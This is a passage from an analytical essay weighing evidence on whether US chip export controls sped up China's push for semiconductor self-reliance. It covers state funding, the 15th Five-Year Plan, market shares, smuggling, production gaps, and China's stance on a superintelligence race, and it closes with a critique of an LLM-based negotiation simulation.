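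The fund's second round was already 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, so growth sped up somewhat from a trend that was already steep. The fund is only part of the public money. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an article from a Washington think tank, estimates total public funding since 2014 at $150 billion, but does not separate what came before and after October 2022.

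Official language changed more. On March 12, 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, the first since the chip rule. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies. It also wants an "independent, controllable" set of computing hardware and software, and more government purchases of products developed in China.

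In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo points out that the previous plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernization, while the new one is much more explicit about bottlenecks and control over critical technology. Another contributor, Martin Chorzempa, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. The release of ChatGPT could explain that increase as well as American controls could, but it is a poor explanation for the harder tone on chips.

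Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the influence of the controls in the plan's measures to reduce wasted computing capacity. Beijing wants a national network that sends computing work to underused data centers, tighter control over where local governments build new ones, and more use of public clouds. Schaefer cites an estimate that only about 28 percent of Chinese computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Local officials had built many data centers without checking demand, so Beijing had reason to intervene even without the controls, but the waste matters more when the country cannot buy all the chips it wants.

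At another Politburo study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi repeated the goal of self-reliance, this time naming advanced chips and basic software as the technologies to concentrate on.

### What Chinese companies bought

CSIS argues that the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance mainly by giving Chinese companies a new reason to buy Chinese chips. The government had pressed them to do so for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were usually better. After 2022 those companies also had to consider that their foreign supply might stop.

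Chipmaking equipment is the best example. Chinese producers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above the official target of 30 percent. Their share reached 40 percent in equipment for etching and depositing thin films, two basic steps in making a chip.

Some of these gains were bound to happen, since a factory that cannot buy an American machine has to buy another one. But CSIS thinks the gains probably came largely from equipment for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly did not restrict. Many factories that could still buy foreign machines therefore chose Chinese ones or were ordered to. Years of subsidies may also have begun to produce results around the same time, but it would be quite a coincidence if that happened only after the controls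 were imposed.

Progress in chips as a whole was much slower. Chinese producers supplied about 30 percent of domestic consumption in 2025, against a target of 70 percent. CSIS also reports that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls, but the main rule came in October, so it can't explain most of that year's fall.

Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, Jensen Huang told the Associated Press, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34 percent and Huawei had 28 percent, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent in a year, to 678,000. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to both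 Washington's restrictions and Beijing's support for Chinese chips. By late November the financial website Cnfol put the domestic share of AI chips above 60 percent.

IDC's shares count chips rather than computing power, so they make the Chinese companies look stronger than they are. Li (2026) makes the same qualification in the headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

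It is harder to say why companies switched. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls convinced them, because nobody can build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next regulation might take away. Castro runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute with corporate supporters. This is sensible business reasoning, but Beijing was also pushing hard, and not only with its quotas for data centers and chip factories:

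- In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.
- The finance ministry proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when government buyers compare bids.
- Subsidies reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips.

Charles Sun, who describes the bidding rule and the electricity subsidies in the DigiChina forum, thinks the state has made Chinese chips the cheapest choice. Zhipu needed to adapt its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips to win large public contracts, and it did so before the new plan was final. Companies would behave this way if the American controls had merely given Beijing a good excuse to favor domestic chips.

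### What happened when Washington loosened the controls

Washington's decisions to license the H20 and later the H200 were close to an experiment in easing its restrictions. The Chinese government limited imports, while Chinese companies wanted more. By late October 2026, three of these companies had ordered over three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards. IDC's figures imply that all suppliers shipped only about two million AI chips in China in the first half of the year.

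These orders also make some forecasts look doubtful. MPAK (2026), in *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* ("Chinese companies have almost completely displaced AMD and Nvidia"), reported that the research firm TrendForce predicted the two American companies' share would fall to 10 percent for the year. Nvidia's share could recover quickly if Beijing lets in even part of what Chinese companies have ordered.

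Smuggling is further evidence that Chinese companies still prefer American chips, since they would not otherwise take such risks to get them. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee by a supporter of the controls, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's AI computing power.

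In September 2025 FDD predicted that Beijing would take advantage of any relaxation of the controls and keep replacing American products. The prediction was right, but this does not prove that the controls made no difference. After Washington banned the H20 in April and allowed it again in July, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington might cut off supplies again.

Beijing's earlier conduct is harder to reconcile with the idea that it needed no American pressure. For years it let Nvidia dominate the market, and according to the trade scholar Cui Fan, it was still hoping for looser controls in mid-2025. If it had wanted Nvidia out regardless of American policy, it could have restricted imports much sooner. Part of the explanation may be that it had to wait until Huawei had something adequate to sell.

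### Where CSIS and FDD agree

CSIS and FDD disagree less than their conclusions suggest. FDD argues against the claim that export controls "only" encourage China to build its own chip industry, which CSIS does not make. CSIS calls China's drive to build one "long-standing" and says the controls gave it new impetus. Both think the controls have hurt China at the frontier. CSIS says they limited China's ability to produce chips more advanced than 7 nanometers, and FDD says they left Chinese AI companies with weaker chips and less computing power.

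CSIS and FDD disagree about the long run. CSIS expects the delay to be temporary and the new Chinese suppliers to last. FDD thinks that lifting the controls would speed up substitution even more, since Chinese companies would stockpile American parts and copy what they could. Feith agrees with FDD and adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls.

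Those industries show that Chinese industrial policy can succeed without foreign pressure. In chips, though, eight years of heavy spending had failed to win over Chinese customers. The evidence therefore best fits the view that American measures accelerated an existing push for self-reliance, most clearly in equipment. In AI chips, Beijing's own orders and import limits explain much of the recent change, and without them many companies would probably buy more from Nvidia. Chen's thesis concludes that the controls delayed China without stopping it and strengthened its resolve.

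### How far behind Chinese production remains

China's faster drive for self-reliance has not brought its chip output close to America's. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that convert chips of different strengths into equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's best. They put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300 equivalents and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent as much. Factories in Taiwan make most of these American chips, so the estimates compare companies more than territories.

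As a rough check, Huawei's 28 percent share in IDC's figures implies about 560,000 chips in six months, or 1.1 million a year. Feith says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If so, a year of Huawei's shipments would equal about 140,000 to 220,000 B300s, or 2 to 3 percent of American output, and somewhat less if many of Huawei's chips were older models. Even with other Chinese chipmakers included, China's total is probably well under a tenth of America's.

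Feith, citing a projection, expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow, perhaps to 17 times by 2027. Feith wants stricter controls, but Chinese AI executives also complain publicly that they are short of computing power.

### Superintelligence or AI across the economy

A country can want its own chips without trying to be first to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found that China was not "obviously talking or behaving" in public as if it were in a race to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They also warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

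Their paper is mainly about the dangers of racing, and for this finding they cite other analysts' articles in a footnote rather than a study of their own. They also argue that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI, which was truer a few years ago than it is now. China has since reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from visiting the United States, and in the same month it proposed requiring licenses to export its best models.

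The Five-Year Plan provides more direct support. Its "AI+" program would put AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government, and also covers international cooperation. Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) described AI as the linchpin of the leadership's plan to modernize industry. The Five-Year Plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one clause, about "exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, did not mention AGI.

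Costigan also reads the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, as "general-purpose" AI, a more modest idea than a machine with human-like intelligence. But the term is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", so it is weak evidence for that reading.

China's import limits may be the strongest evidence that it is not racing to build superintelligence. Its leaders left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers. If they believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, they would want every H200 they could get. They did make exceptions for training, so they evidently care about having strong models, but not above everything else.

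Some evidence supports the opposite view. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said that he wants to build general AI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". The Five-Year Plan also includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would help train very large models, and research toward a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". A secret program, moreover, would leave few public signs.

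Some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence, and the state is keeping that option open without organizing the economy around it. The shortage of chips may be part of the reason. A government whose companies cannot match American training runs has good reason to concentrate on using AI well, so the controls may have discouraged a race for superintelligence while encouraging one for chips. But the preference for practical use is older than the controls. "AI+" follows the pattern of "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy for spreading internet technology through the economy.

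China is competing in a broader sense. The plan refers to "fierce international competition" and the need to gain the "strategic initiative", and Chorzempa finds it strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan of 2025. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier, Chinese science officials mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers now notice confidence. According to the defense publisher Janes, the plan also prioritizes the military's shift to "intelligentized" warfare.

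### A simulated US-China negotiation

One recent experiment seems to suggest that the two sides will always form rival blocs. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had language models play the people and organizations that a policy affects. For the October 2022 chip rule, they created 13 actors, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chip factories and AI labs, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the European Union and India. They gave each actor a profile of its goals, red lines and past actions, drawn from public records.

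The actors first spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another, but almost none changed position. Companies on both sides wanted milder controls. The model playing China's government preferred to keep the existing controls because they gave it a mandate for self-reliance.

In the next exercise, each actor could propose joint projects, which the others could accept, reject or amend. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. One group planned a secure Western supply chain, with a factory in Arizona that would not serve China. The Chinese group set up a $50 billion national chip fund. But when the researchers told every actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members, and these agreed on deals such as a category of weaker chips that both sides would verify and allow.

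Le and colleagues caution that this contrast is "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding". A different prompt produced frequent cooperation instead of total separation, so the zero mostly reflects the models' default assumptions. The training data for the models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, runs to about 2024 and probably includes a great deal about how China responded to the rule. Output claiming that Beijing benefits from the controls may simply repeat a common opinion from that coverage.

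The profiles also come from public records, which contain far more accusations than private bargaining. The benchmark's main scores measure whether a law passes, whom it affects and whether it helps or harms them, so a good score would not show that the system can predict deals between governments. In London in 2025, the real governments traded rare-earth exports for relief from American restrictions, and in 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI.
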